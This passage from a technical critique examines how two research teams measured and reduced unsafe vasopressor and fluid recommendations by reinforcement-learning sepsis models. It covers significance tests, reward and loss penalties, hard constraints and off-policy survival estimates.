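The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Overlap may explain the gap, since a decision that matches two scenarios would count only once in the total. Only A and C, or B and D, can overlap, because the other pairs require blood pressures that exclude each other. A and C can share at most 356 decisions, the whole of C. At least 644 decisions would therefore have to match both B and D, which means maximum vasopressor and maximum fluid for a patient with high blood pressure and over 10 litres of surplus fluid. That would be more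 than a fifth of the unsafe decisions in B, which is possible but seems high. The main text does not explain the difference. The published relative reduction fits the lower total, and with 22,489 the AI Clinician's advantage would be nearly 11%.

Even on the more favourable figure, the program recommended around 20,000 doses of a kind its developers call "obviously" dangerous. Recommending such doses slightly less often than doctors gave them is weak evidence that the program is safe, particularly if some of the doctors had good reasons for giving them.

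### What the z-test assumes

Festor and colleagues used a z-test to judge whether the differences between doctors and program could be due to chance. It divides the difference between two proportions by the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p_AI − p_clinicians) / √[ p(1 − p) × 2/N ]

Here p is the average of the two proportions and N is the number of decisions by each side. The authors ran the test on the scenarios separately, but it works the same way on the totals:

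- p_AI = 20,079 / 984,269 = 0.02040
- p_clinicians = 21,489 / 984,269 = 0.02183
- p = 0.02112, which makes the denominator 0.000205
- z = −0.00143 / 0.000205 = −7.0

(The published formula averages the clinicians' proportion with itself, presumably a misprint. Taken literally it gives −6.9.)

Researchers usually call a result significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Chance alone would produce a value at least as extreme as 7 about three times in a trillion.

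The data justify far less certainty than that, because the test treats every decision as independent even though the same patients appear repeatedly. If a woman's blood pressure stays at 52 all night and her doctor decides to watch and wait, that one judgement produces several "unsafe" data points.

A rough calculation shows that correlation between points from the same patient could make the result statistically insignificant. If the 2022 data came from the same 17,083 admissions as the 2018 model, each admission contributed about 58 points. That is four times the average of 14.4 four-hour steps that Komorowski and colleagues gave in 2019, so the points may be hourly, although the main text of the 2022 article doesn't state the interval. When each patient contributes m points with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 58 points, a correlation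 of only 0.21 multiplies the variance by about 13 and brings z down to −1.96, the usual threshold for significance. Readings and treatment from neighbouring hours of one patient's stay could easily be that correlated. If all of a patient's points were identical, z would be about −0.9.

The formula is also meant for two separate sets of patients, but the team judged the doctors and the AI Clinician on the same ones. If both tend to go wrong on the same difficult patients, this error has the opposite effect and overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them. A sounder test would compare the two within each patient and estimate the margin of error by resampling whole patients. The York team avoided the worst of the problem by counting each patient only once.

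The small gap is also hard to trust because the AI Clinician gives the same advice to everyone in a group. If the 2022 analysis kept the 750 groups of the 2018 model, an average group contained about 1,300 decision points, nearly as many as the 1,410 decisions that make up the program's entire advantage over the doctors. Different advice in a few groups with low blood pressure could remove that advantage or double it. In their 2018 experiment, Gottesman and colleagues found that regrouping patients changes most of the advice.

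The totals are best read as showing that the AI Clinician and the doctors made these decisions at about the same rate.

### Were the doctors wrong?

The comparison also depends on whether "unsafe" decisions were really mistakes. To investigate this, Festor and colleagues trained a model for each scenario to predict from a patient's features whether the doctor would make the unsafe decision. They used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They then calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a prediction.

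In scenario A, doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who had a low SOFA score and low lactate, were not sedated, and had received little fluid so far. These patients were mostly less sick, and the authors suggest that doctors tolerated the low pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well. This explanation is reasonable, since low lactate suggests that the tissues are getting enough oxygen even when blood pressure is low.

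The patients in Scenario C were also less sick, but they passed little urine and had a low fluid balance. They probably did need fluid, so the label looks more convincing here.

The patients in B were sicker and passed a lot of urine. The paper's tentative explanation is that some had needed a high dose earlier and stayed on it by mistake. In D, the unsafe decision was associated with low urine output, which fits the common habit of giving more fluid to get the kidneys working.

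These explanations are hypotheses, and the authors do not report checking them against the doctors' notes. Some of the associations are also nearly circular. Patients in A had received little fluid, but A is defined partly by giving little or no fluid. Similarly, a high fluid balance predicts D, which requires a surplus of more than 10 litres.

Festor and colleagues attributed most of the remaining under- and overdosing to factors missing from the records, such as time pressure and limited resources. They added that some of it may have been deliberate or involved dying patients who were left in the data.

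The filter for dying patients had a gap that directly affects scenario A. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020), a replication of the AI Clinician at MIT, reports that the filter removed patients only if they died within 24 hours of the end of the data window, had received vasopressor at some point, and were no longer on it at the end. A dying patient whose doctors decided never to start vasopressor would stay in the data. Each time point at which her blood pressure was below 55 and she got little or no fluid would count as an unsafe decision.

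Even so, end-of-life care is probably not the main explanation for A. Dying patients usually have failing organs and high lactate, and the feature analysis showed the opposite pattern. It seems more likely that in most of these cases doctors chose to tolerate a low reading in a patient who was fairly well.

Some labels in scenario B may also be false because of how the records summarise each step. According to Ji and colleagues, the AI Clinician's data give the highest vasopressor dose within each four-hour step. A doctor who promptly cut a large dose as blood pressure rose could therefore appear to have given the maximum to a patient with high pressure. This would affect the Imperial count only if the team summarised doses in the same way.

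The AI Clinician could avoid scenario A, and so score better than the doctors, by giving vasopressor to every fairly well patient with a MAP of 54. If those patients did not need the drug, the better score would reflect overtreatment. Comparing outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions might help show whether they needed it, but the Imperial team did not do this because the effect of treatment is hard to estimate from old records. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, so a simple comparison of deaths could make leaving low blood pressure untreated look beneficial.

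### Large doses with few precedents

Critics of the AI Clinician also worried that it might recommend treatments because doctors had seldom tried them. A dose given to only a few patients can have an excellent record by luck. Suppose 80% of patients in a certain state survive, whatever dose they receive. If six of them get an unusual dose, the chance that all six survive is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. With ten unusual doses and six patients on each, the chance that at least one dose has a perfect record is about 95%. A program that selects the dose with the highest value will tend to pick one of these.

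The AI Clinician calculates values from chains of transitions rather than raw survival, but small samples distort these values too. Its developers had tried to prevent this by dropping rare transitions. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never made.

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the system from the developers' published code. In 15 of the 750 states, the rebuilt program recommended an action that doctors had taken at most 1% of the time. In one state they examined closely, which occurred 632 times in the training data, patients' readings were mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Doctors most often gave these patients 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, a choice they made 161 times. The program recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per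 minute of vasopressor, which doctors had chosen six times.

Ji and colleagues then read the notes of one patient in this state, a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. X-ray reports had shown signs of fluid in her lungs about 12 hours into her stay. Her doctors had reduced or stopped both drugs by the time of the recommendation, and they later gave her diuretics to remove fluid. She went home in good condition. The program would have restarted both drugs at larger doses, which the researchers thought would probably have increased her risk of fluid overload.

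The researchers then simulated the patient's course as the program predicted it. In two of five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and watch her first. Her simulated blood pressure also hardly changed after the vasopressor, although her real blood pressure had responded clearly to an earlier dose.

This is good evidence that the problem exists, but not that it is common. The 15 states are 2% of the total, and the researchers looked for extreme cases. They said only that the high vasopressor doses "may be linked to small sample sizes". Their data also differed slightly, with 20,090 admissions instead of 17,083.

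Two other groups mainly found too little treatment. Gottesman and colleagues reported in 2018 that the sepsis policies they trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program rated the untried alternative more highly. Their 2019 guidelines mention excessive vasopressor dosing only as a hypothetical result of rewarding blood pressure alone. Neither article is fully independent criticism, because Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-authored both.

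Jeter, Josef and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from the published methods (*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). They used 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and hourly time steps instead of four-hour ones. In the patient they presented, the program recommended no treatment for long stretches while mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg.

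Jeter and colleagues also warned that the AI Clinician could learn the opposite error, giving vasopressor to patients with normal blood pressure. If a patient's pressure falls, a doctor gives vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within four hours, the summary of that period may show a normal pressure alongside a dose of vasopressor. They explained how this error might happen but did not measure whether it did.

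Komorowski and colleagues objected that Jeter's group had used different patients and a different model, and had drawn conclusions from a single "cherry-picked" case. These are fair reasons not to treat the result as a finding about the AI Clinician. The patient's real doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which Komorowski's group also called "a very unusual decision". That decision seems less unusual given the Imperial count of 2022, in which doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid at more than half of the points where the MAP was below 55.

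The four Imperial scenarios depend on a patient's pressures, fluid balance and dose, so they don't test whether the program favours doses that doctors rarely gave to similar patients. The recommendation that Ji and colleagues examined would pass all four. The readings in that state were mostly normal, so A and C would not apply. The vasopressor dose was far below the limit of 0.65 in B, and 848 mL over four hours is 212 mL an hour, under the limit of 240 in D. To find such cases, the Imperial team would have had to check how often doctors gave each recommended dose to patients in the same state, and how far that dose exceeded the one doctors usually gave. The Boston records contain the data for both checks.

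## Retraining the models with penalties

Both teams retrained their models with a penalty for unsafe doses rather than a ban on them. The York engineers added the penalty to the error that their network is trained to minimise, and the Imperial team subtracted it from the reward. Far fewer patients had a dose jump under the retrained York model, but the AI Clinician's unsafe recommendations fell by only about 6%.

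### The last dose as an input

Jia and colleagues made two changes to the York model. The first was to add a patient feature, the change in vasopressor dose relative to the previous dose. The network already had some information about earlier drugs, but nothing that directly compared one dose with the next. With the new feature, it could in principle learn that a large dose affects a patient who was on no vasopressor differently from one who was already on a high dose.

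The feature brought the total back to 48, the number used in the model of Raghu and colleagues. The York team had dropped one of those original features, the number of time steps so far, reasoning that doctors would not stop treating a patient just because they had been treating her for a long time.

The published description does not make clear which two doses the feature compares. On a ward, the model gives its advice before the doctor has chosen the dose for the next four hours, so the feature can only use earlier doses. The records, however, already contain that next dose. If the feature included it, the network had partial information about the doctor's choice, and its advice would look closer to the doctors' in the test than it would on a ward.

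### A penalty in the loss

The second change was to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible (requirement R3 calls it the cost function). The new version has three terms:

L(θ) = average of [Q_target − Q(s, a; θ)]² + λ₁ × max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ × max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The first term measures how far the network's Q-value is from its target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The second term comes from the original model and discourages Q-values beyond plus or minus 20. The York team added the third term. V_change is the dose the network recommends minus the dose in the previous step, and the term is zero unless the two doses differ by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count, but the published formula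 doesn't give their values.

The model can recommend only five vasopressor doses, one for each level, so the changes that the third term penalises are easy to list. The changes below are the same whether the dose rises or falls.

| Move between levels | Doses | Change | Excess over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0 and 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.036 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.04 and 0.786 | 0.746 | none |
| 2 and 4 | 0.135 and 0.786 | 0.651 | none |
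| 3 and 4 | 0.27 and 0.786 | 0.516 | none |
| 0 and 3 | 0 and 0.27 | 0.27 | none |

Only one of the ten possible pairs of levels carries a penalty. This form of penalty would suit a model that could recommend any dose, because the penalty would grow with the size of the jump. With five fixed doses, the excess is either zero or 0.036, and λ₂ would have to be about 28 for a jump to add as much to the loss as an error of one point in a Q-value.

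A move from level 1 to level 4 is not penalised, just as it was not counted as a dose jump. The model could therefore recommend 0.04 for four hours and then the maximum without a penalty in training. It does not seem to have done this on a large scale, since it recommended vasopressor less often after retraining, and keeping patients on 0.04 would have had the opposite effect. But Jia and colleagues put every change from 0 to 0.75 into a single class, so their table doesn't show how many patients went from 0.04 to the maximum. A limit of 0.6 would have covered those moves and the ones from level 2.

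The penalty may miss sudden changes in a second way. The training data contain the doses that doctors gave, so "the dose in the previous step" most naturally means the doctor's dose. Suppose a doctor keeps a patient on 0.27 all day. The model could recommend zero at noon and 0.786 at four o'clock, and each recommendation would be within 0.75 of the doctor's 0.27. Training would penalise neither, although the recommended dose had jumped by 0.786.

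### A term with no slope

As printed, the third term has a more basic problem. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. But V_change depends on the network only through an *argmax*, which picks the action with the highest Q-value, and a small change in the weights almost never changes that action.

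Suppose a patient's last dose was zero, and the network gives a Q-value of 9.05 to no vasopressor and 9.07 to the maximum dose. It recommends the maximum, and the third term equals 0.036 × λ₂. A slight adjustment of the weights then moves the two values closer together, to 9.051 and 9.069, but the network still recommends the maximum and the term does not change. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal that the adjustment helped. The term changes only when the two Q-values cross, and then it drops abruptly to zero. A term of this kind would not influence the weights, however large λ₂ is.

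The team may well have trained the model with something other than the printed formula. Jia and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on "the output Q-values" when the recommended dose jumps, which does not quite match the formula. If the program multiplied the excess by the Q-value of the recommended dose, gradient descent would push that Q-value down whenever it was positive, and the penalty would work. The program could also have replaced the single recommended dose with an average of all five, weighted towards those with high Q-values, because such an average shifts smoothly as the model's weights change. What the penalty did depends on the code, which the team released on GitHub.

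Models that output a dose directly avoid this difficulty. *Reinforcement learning for sepsis* describes one that can recommend any dose in a continuous range. The researchers added a penalty to the loss of the network that chooses the dose, to stop the model recommending minimal doses to the sickest patients. A small change in that network's weights changes the dose slightly, so a penalty on the dose has a gradient that training can follow.

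Jia and colleagues report one retrained model with both changes and none with only one of them, so the improvement could have come from the new feature or from chance differences between two training runs, rather than from the penalty. A safety assessor should care which it was, even if a hospital might not as long as the advice was steadier, because the penalty is the team's main evidence that the model meets R3, the requirement for a cost function that penalises hazardous behaviour.

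### 170 patients instead of 756

After retraining, the number of test patients with a dose jump fell by 77.5%, from 756 to 170 of the 2,160. That is still nearly three times the 60 patients whose doctors had made such a jump.

The retrained model also recommended vasopressor less often, 24% of the time instead of 38%, which explains some of the fall in jumps but not most of it. If jumps had fallen only in proportion to the use of the drug, about 480 patients would still have had a jump. The same rough adjustment also makes the retrained model compare better with doctors. Doctors gave vasopressor 15% of the time, and relative to how often each used the drug, the model's figure is about 1.8 times theirs.

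Jia and colleagues judged that the retrained model met R0, the requirement that sudden changes be close to clinician practice, because it met the five supporting requirements. But the first model had also met those five and still failed R0. The count of 170 is much better evidence, and it supports the more modest claim that retraining removed most of the excess jumps, but not all.

### Thirty points for an unsafe dose

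Festor and colleagues kept the AI Clinician's final reward of plus or minus 100, but deducted 30 points wherever a doctor's decision in the training records matched one of the four unsafe scenarios. The program could now lose points partway through a patient's record as well as at the end.

They retrained the program with Q-learning, a method that adjusts its estimates one recorded step at a time:

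new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The step size α is small, so each record moves the estimate only part of the way towards its target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). The 2018 program used policy iteration, so the team changed the learning method and the reward together. Without a run of Q-learning with the old reward, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two programs comes from the penalty.

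Take the invented woman of 68 again, and suppose that her blood pressure falls before it recovers.

| Step | MAP | Doctor's treatment over four hours | Scenario | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | No vasopressor, 40 mL of fluid | None | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | No vasopressor, 40 mL of fluid | A | −30 |
| 3 | 66 | Low-dose vasopressor, 200 mL of fluid | None | +100 (alive at 90 days) |

The treatment is identical in the first two steps, and only the second costs anything, because her MAP is then below 55.

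Suppose the program currently assigns a value of 80 to the best action at step 3. The target for the doctor's choice at step 2 is then −30 + 0.99 × 80, or 49.2. Under the old reward it would have been 79.2. Suppose the program also assigns a value of 70 to a low dose of vasopressor at step 2. Under the old reward it would have left her untreated, but now it recommends the drug.

The penalty does not carry back to step 1, because the target for that step uses the value of the best action at step 2, not the action the doctor took. The best action is now the vasopressor, valued at 70, so the target is 0.99 × 70, or 69.3. This is sensible, since the program would not repeat the doctor's choice. However, training with the penalty will lead the program to act early only when every option at the later step is poor.

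Because the program learns from records, it can lose points only for unsafe doses that doctors gave. Festor and Komorowski write in the University of York post that the penalty applied when the program suggested an unsafe dose, but in their article it applies to clinicians' recorded decisions. The difference matters little where doctors often made the unsafe decision, as in scenario A. If no doctor ever gave a particular overdose to a particular kind of patient, there is no record to penalise, and the only safeguard is that the program also has no evidence in favour of that dose.

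### What the penalty is worth in survival

Festor and colleagues chose the size of the deduction by trial and error and reported that 30 points was "necessary and sufficient" to alter the policy. A smaller penalty can easily have no effect, because the program always recommends the action with the highest Q-value. For example, if leaving a patient untreated scores 20 points higher than the next-best action, deducting 10 points does not change the recommendation, but deducting 30 does.

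The final reward is 200 points higher for a patient who lives than for one who dies, so each percentage point of survival is worth 2 points. The 30-point penalty therefore equals 15 percentage points of survival if the outcome follows at once, and about 17 if it is 14 steps away. The retrained program will still recommend an unsafe dose in any kind of patient for whom the records seem to show a survival benefit larger than the penalty.

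The records could wrongly show such a benefit, because doctors mostly left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Suppose that, in one state, 90% of the untreated patients survived and only 70% of those who got a vasopressor, because the treated patients were sicker in ways that the state doesn't capture. Ignoring the discount, the Q-values are 80 for no treatment and 40 for a vasopressor. The penalty lowers the first to 50, but this false gap of 40 is larger than the penalty, so the program still recommends no treatment.

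A deduction of more than 200 points would outweigh any possible difference in survival, so it would come close to a prohibition, at least where the records contain a safe alternative. Festor and colleagues note that a team can tune the penalty for each scenario to balance safety against performance, but they report results for only one setting. Counts of unsafe advice at 60, 100 and 200 points would have shown whether the remaining cases came from too small a penalty or from something no penalty could fix.

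### 18,929 unsafe recommendations left

The retrained AI Clinician recommended an unsafe dose at 18,929 decision points, 12% fewer than the doctors. Festor and colleagues lead with this comparison, but about half of the difference existed before retraining, when the original program already made slightly fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors.

| | York model: patients with a dose jump, out of 2,160 | AI Clinician: unsafe decisions, out of 984,269 |
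|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 | 21,489 |
| Before retraining | 756 | 20,079 |
| After retraining | 170 | 18,929 |
| Reduction from retraining | 78% | 6% |

One column counts patients and the other counts decisions, and the York model had much more room to improve. Even so, a safety measure that leaves 94% of the unsafe recommendations in place has had little effect. The retrained program had a lower rate than the original in three scenarios and did not differ significantly in the fourth.

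The retrained program also recommended low-dose vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that in scenarios A and C it was correcting low blood pressure that would otherwise have gone untreated. This is plausible for A, but it can't be the whole explanation for C, where only giving fluid avoids the penalty.

Under A, the smallest dose of vasopressor is enough to avoid the penalty, even if it barely raises the patient's blood pressure. Higher doses do not reduce the penalty further, so the shift to low doses is to be expected whether the program had learned to treat low pressure or only to avoid the penalty. A penalty based on the next pressure reading would better distinguish these explanations, because it would stop only when the patient's pressure rose. However, it would also penalize the program for patients who do not respond to any dose.

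### Penalties described as constraints

Both teams describe their penalties as constraints. Jia and colleagues wrote in 2020 about modifying the model to respect a "safety constraint", which they defined as reducing the rate of sudden large changes. Festor and colleagues reported retraining the AI Clinician with "added safety constraints". Both retrained models can still, in principle, recommend any of the 25 actions, and the penalty only makes them less likely to recommend some.

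The retrained AI Clinician still lacks the fixed rules whose absence Jia had identified as a hazard. A hospital manager who read that the program now had safety constraints could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it would never advise withholding treatment at a MAP of 50.

A hard constraint would come closer to what she expects. It could be a short piece of software between the AI Clinician and the doctor. When the AI Clinician proposes a pair of doses, the software would check the patient's latest MAP, CVP and fluid balance against the four rules and block the proposal if it matches a scenario. Applied to the same records with the same readings, this check would reduce 18,929 unsafe recommendations to zero without retraining.

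The zero would be weak evidence that the replacement advice was safe, because the rules identify doses to avoid but not which dose to give instead. For a patient in scenario A, the software could fall back on the permitted action with the highest Q-value, but that value may be based on only a few patients, and the dose may be unusually large. It could choose the permitted dose closest to the original, which would usually be a very small amount of vasopressor. Or it could withhold the recommendation and alert the doctor.

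The last option seems best for a first trial. It would affect about one decision point in 50, and an alert that an untreated patient has a blood pressure of 50 is useful in itself. But the program would give no advice on some of the patients in most danger.

With only these four rules, the software would always have at least one permitted pair of doses. A patient with high pressure, high CVP and a large fluid surplus meets the conditions for both B and D, which together exclude the top level of each drug and leave 16 of the 25 pairs. Adding rules could create conflicts. If a patient has low pressure, low CVP and fluid in the lungs, C requires some fluid, but a strict new rule against giving fluid to such patients would forbid it. Someone would have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

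The other difficulty is that the software can't recognise exceptions unless somebody records them in a form it can read. For example, a patient with a bleed around the brain may need a pressure above 95, and a dying patient may have agreed with her doctors not to have vasopressors. As long as the AI Clinician only advises, a wrongly blocked recommendation does limited harm, since the doctor can still give the dose. The same block would be much more dangerous in a system that controlled the pump.

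A fixed check also depends on accurate readings. If the sensor in an artery sits too high relative to the heart, it shows a falsely low pressure, and the software would reject correct advice. The check is also valid only when it runs. Advice to give no vasopressor may pass at a MAP of 60 and be unsafe an hour later at 50, so the software would have to repeat the check throughout the four hours.

The equivalent constraint on dose jumps is simpler. The model could choose a change in dose, such as a small increase, a small decrease or no change, instead of the dose itself. A jump from zero to the maximum would then be impossible because the model would not have that option. The engineers would still need to include a way to raise the dose quickly when a patient's blood pressure collapses.

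### One action for a whole group

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later experiment by the Imperial group, used a version of the AI Clinician that still sorted every four-hour block of patient data into one of 750 states. The 2022 retraining probably grouped the data in the same way. If so, a single recommendation had to cover patients on both sides of a blood-pressure threshold, which would weaken a penalty and make the threshold harder to enforce.

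Suppose group 312 contains 100 patients for whom doctors chose no vasopressor and very little fluid, and 30 of them had a MAP below 55. Each of those 30 records loses 30 points, and the other 70 lose nothing. The patients share one Q-value, so it falls by the average penalty of 9 points. The penalty that looked like 15 percentage points of survival now amounts to 4.5 percentage points.

Raising the penalty would not solve this, because the program has one action for all 100 patients in the group. A large enough penalty would make it recommend vasopressor for all of them, including the 70 whose pressure was above the threshold and who may not need the drug. A smaller penalty would leave the other 30 untreated.

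This could explain why so many unsafe recommendations remained, although the article doesn't test it. Smaller groups that separated patients by blood pressure would help with A and B, but each group would have even fewer records. The York model has no groups, so a working penalty could apply to each patient's own readings. The check on the final dose avoids the problem in either model because it compares the dose with the individual patient's readings.

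### Newer methods

Since the two safety studies, researchers have built methods that address safety during offline learning, which uses fixed records and no new trials on patients. These methods address two different weaknesses.

The first is the tendency to overrate treatments with few precedents. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes a model trained on the Boston records with conservative Q-learning, which deliberately underestimates the reward from treatments that are rare in the data. The usual version adds a term of this kind to the loss:

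β × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded) ]

The sum runs over all available actions, and β sets the strength of the effect. The term gets smaller when the Q-value of the recorded action rises relative to the others. Unlike the York penalty as printed, it changes smoothly with every Q-value, so gradient descent can act on it. The model also uses intermediate rewards based on Apache II, a score of how ill an intensive-care patient is.

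Its authors call this a high safety standard, and it is well suited to preventing the kind of recommendation that Ji and colleagues found, a large dose that doctors had given only six times in the same state. It does not solve the problem in scenario A, where doctors made the "unsafe" decision more than half the time when they could, because a method that favours common decisions would tend to preserve it.

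The second weakness is that common treatment can itself be unsafe. In 2025, Yan et al., in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, added a constraint based on medical knowledge of physiological safety limits, partly to cover cases where the training data contain unsafe treatment. Methods of this type usually give each unsafe event a cost c and then solve:

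maximise the expected total of r, subject to the expected total of c ≤ d

The limit d applies to the expected total of unsafe events. The Imperial team fixed a penalty of 30 points and accepted whatever number of unsafe decisions resulted. If a team sets d instead, training finds the penalty needed to meet it. This suits a safety case better, because clinicians can debate an acceptable rate of untreated low blood pressure much more easily than the size of a penalty in reward points. But d limits only an average, so it can be met across thousands of patients while one of them gets a dangerous dose.

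Yan and colleagues claim theoretical guarantees that policies satisfying their constraints stay within safe and reliable regions and perform close to the best policy that the data support. These guarantees can cover only the limits that someone has specified, and they depend on how well the records predict a patient's response. On the Boston data, the researchers report that estimated mortality was 78% lower and reward 51% higher than with clinicians' decisions.

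The 78% reduction in mortality, estimated from old records, is hard to believe as a forecast. If 20% of patients died under their doctors' care, a reduction that large would lower the death rate to 4.4% through a change in the doses of two drugs that hospitals already use. The figure also doesn't measure safety. A count of unsafe recommendations before and after adding the constraint, like those the York and Imperial teams published, would better show whether the constraint works.

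## Estimated patient outcomes under the safer policies

A policy that gives fewer dangerous doses could still lead to more deaths if it withheld doses that were keeping patients alive. Both teams estimated patient outcomes under their policies before and after retraining. The York team's figures show retraining removing about three quarters of the estimated improvement over doctors, while the Imperial team concluded that making its policy safer had barely worsened outcomes. Neither set of estimates is reliable enough to establish whether the safer policies would lead to worse outcomes.

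### Two estimates from 500 patients

Nobody had treated a patient according to either policy, so both teams relied on off-policy evaluation, which uses records of treatment under one policy to predict how another would perform. The method estimates the new policy's value, which Gottesman and colleagues define as the total reward expected from following it. Researchers can calculate this estimate from a fitted model of how patients respond, or by giving more weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends.

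Suppose that 500 patients have low blood pressure at noon (all numbers in this example are invented). At both noon and four o'clock, doctors give a vasopressor to 20% of patients with low pressure, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Neither the doctors nor the policy would give it to a patient whose pressure has recovered.

At noon, 100 patients get the drug. By four o'clock, 70 have recovered, and 63 of those survive. The other 30 still have low blood pressure. Doctors treat 6 of the 30 again, and 3 of those survive.

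Jia and colleagues fitted a model to the records to estimate how patients move between states and what rewards follow. They used the model to calculate each policy's value, then averaged it over the test patients. In the example, 70% of treated patients recover, and 90% of those survive. The other 30% need a second dose, and 50% of those survive. Expected survival under the new policy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%.

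A model can also learn from patients who followed the new policy for only part of their stay. Suppose doctors gave the drug at four o'clock to 48 other patients, who had low pressure and had received nothing at noon. A model that uses only the present state pools them with the 6. But a patient whose pressure is still low after four hours of treatment is probably sicker than an untreated patient with low pressure. If 60% of the pooled 54 survive, the model's estimate rises to 81%, although the patients who followed the new policy throughout did no better.

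The other method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

w = product over all steps of [ chance that the new policy gives this treatment / chance that doctors give it ]

value = Σ(w × outcome) / Σw

Patients who had low pressure and went untreated get a weight of zero. Each of the 70 who recovered after one dose gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and each of the 6 who had two doses gets 5 × 5, or 25. Estimated survival is (63 × 5 + 3 × 25) / (70 × 5 + 6 × 25), which is again 78%.

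Six of the 500 patients now account for 30% of the total weight. If one more of those six had survived, the estimate would have been 83%. Researchers measure this dependence on a few patients with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is about 45 here.

For its estimates, the Imperial team cites a 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues on high-confidence off-policy evaluation, a method based on importance sampling, but the main text of the team's article doesn't give the exact formula. The 2018 evaluation of the AI Clinician used the weighted version shown above, according to *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions.

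### Fourteen decisions in a row

Real patients go through many more than two decisions. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each of 14 steps, about one patient in 16,000 would match the policy throughout. The Boston data behind the AI Clinician contain 17,083 admissions, so the estimate could depend on whether a single patient lived. With 80% agreement at each step, about 750 patients would match.

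In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues reported that one sepsis policy had an effective sample size of only "a few dozen", from a cohort of 3,855 patients. Effective sample sizes are generally larger for policies that stay close to what doctors do. They concluded that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. But the AI Clinician's promised benefit comes from departing from that practice, especially by giving vasopressors much more often.

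A fitted model avoids the extremely large weights that importance sampling can produce, but it must predict what happens after doses that few patients received. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which presents a newer sepsis treatment model, likewise notes that importance sampling estimates vary widely when the evaluated policy differs from the clinicians' policy, and that simulation is only as good as the simulated patients.

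### Three quarters of the gain

The two columns below use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column. The Imperial ranges are interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of the estimates.

| | York model | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.16 | 0 (−1.5 to 0.6) |
| Before retraining | 10.9 | 99.5 (99.5 to 99.5) |
| After retraining | 8.07 | 90 (89.2 to 90) |
| Share of the gain over doctors lost in retraining | 76% | 10% |

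Retraining reduced the York model's estimated gain over doctors from 3.74 points to 0.91. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that the original policy had the higher value but preferred the retrained one because it was safer and still scored above doctors.

The points convert only roughly into survival rates. If York kept the original model's final reward of plus or minus 15, and we ignore the effects of SOFA, lactate and discounting on the score, survival would be 74% under doctors, 86% under the original policy and 77% under the retrained one. A fall in deaths from 26% to 14% under the original policy would be surprisingly large, so much of the gain that retraining removed may never have existed.

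The remaining 0.91 is doubtful too. York calculated the doctors' 7.16 directly from the rewards in the test records, but the values for both policies came from the fitted model. If the model slightly overestimated every patient's outcome, it would inflate any policy's value relative to the doctors'. The team could have checked for this by evaluating the clinician policy with the same model to see whether it also scored 7.16. The paper reports no such check and gives no margin of error.

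The comparison between the two York policies is sounder, because the team evaluated both in the same way and added the penalty to the loss without changing the reward. It still doesn't prove that making the policy safer would cause more deaths. Retraining brought the model's use of vasopressor closer to the doctors', and a policy that behaves more like doctors should also have a score closer to theirs.

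### A score of 99.5 out of 100

Festor and colleagues do not state the size of the survival reward in their main text, but their scores fit within the 2018 scale of −100 to 100.

On that scale, without discounting, a value of 99.5 means that 399 of every 400 patients would survive, which is not believable for sepsis in intensive care. With the 2018 discount, a typical patient's value could not reach 99.5, because a reward of 100 after 14 steps counts for only 87. Either the team discounted less or it used a different scale.

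The doctors' score of zero is just as odd, since it implies that half the patients died. The 2018 study had put doctors at 56.9, and York's figure for patients from the same hospital suggests that about a quarter died. The zero doesn't seem to be a baseline from which the Imperial team measured the other scores, because adding 99.5 to 56.9 gives 156.4, and the scale stops at 100. Anyone with the patient records can check the doctors' score by counting the survivors, without off-policy evaluation.

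The range around 99.5 has no visible width, but the estimate may be less precise than this suggests. Festor and colleagues calculated the range by bootstrapping. They drew 2,000 random samples from the records, with some patients included more than once, and recalculated the estimate for each sample. If a group of survivors holds nearly all the weight, most of these samples will give a value close to 100, even if the records provide little evidence about other patients. An effective sample size would have shown whether the weight was this concentrated, but the main text doesn't report one.

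### Did safety cost survival?

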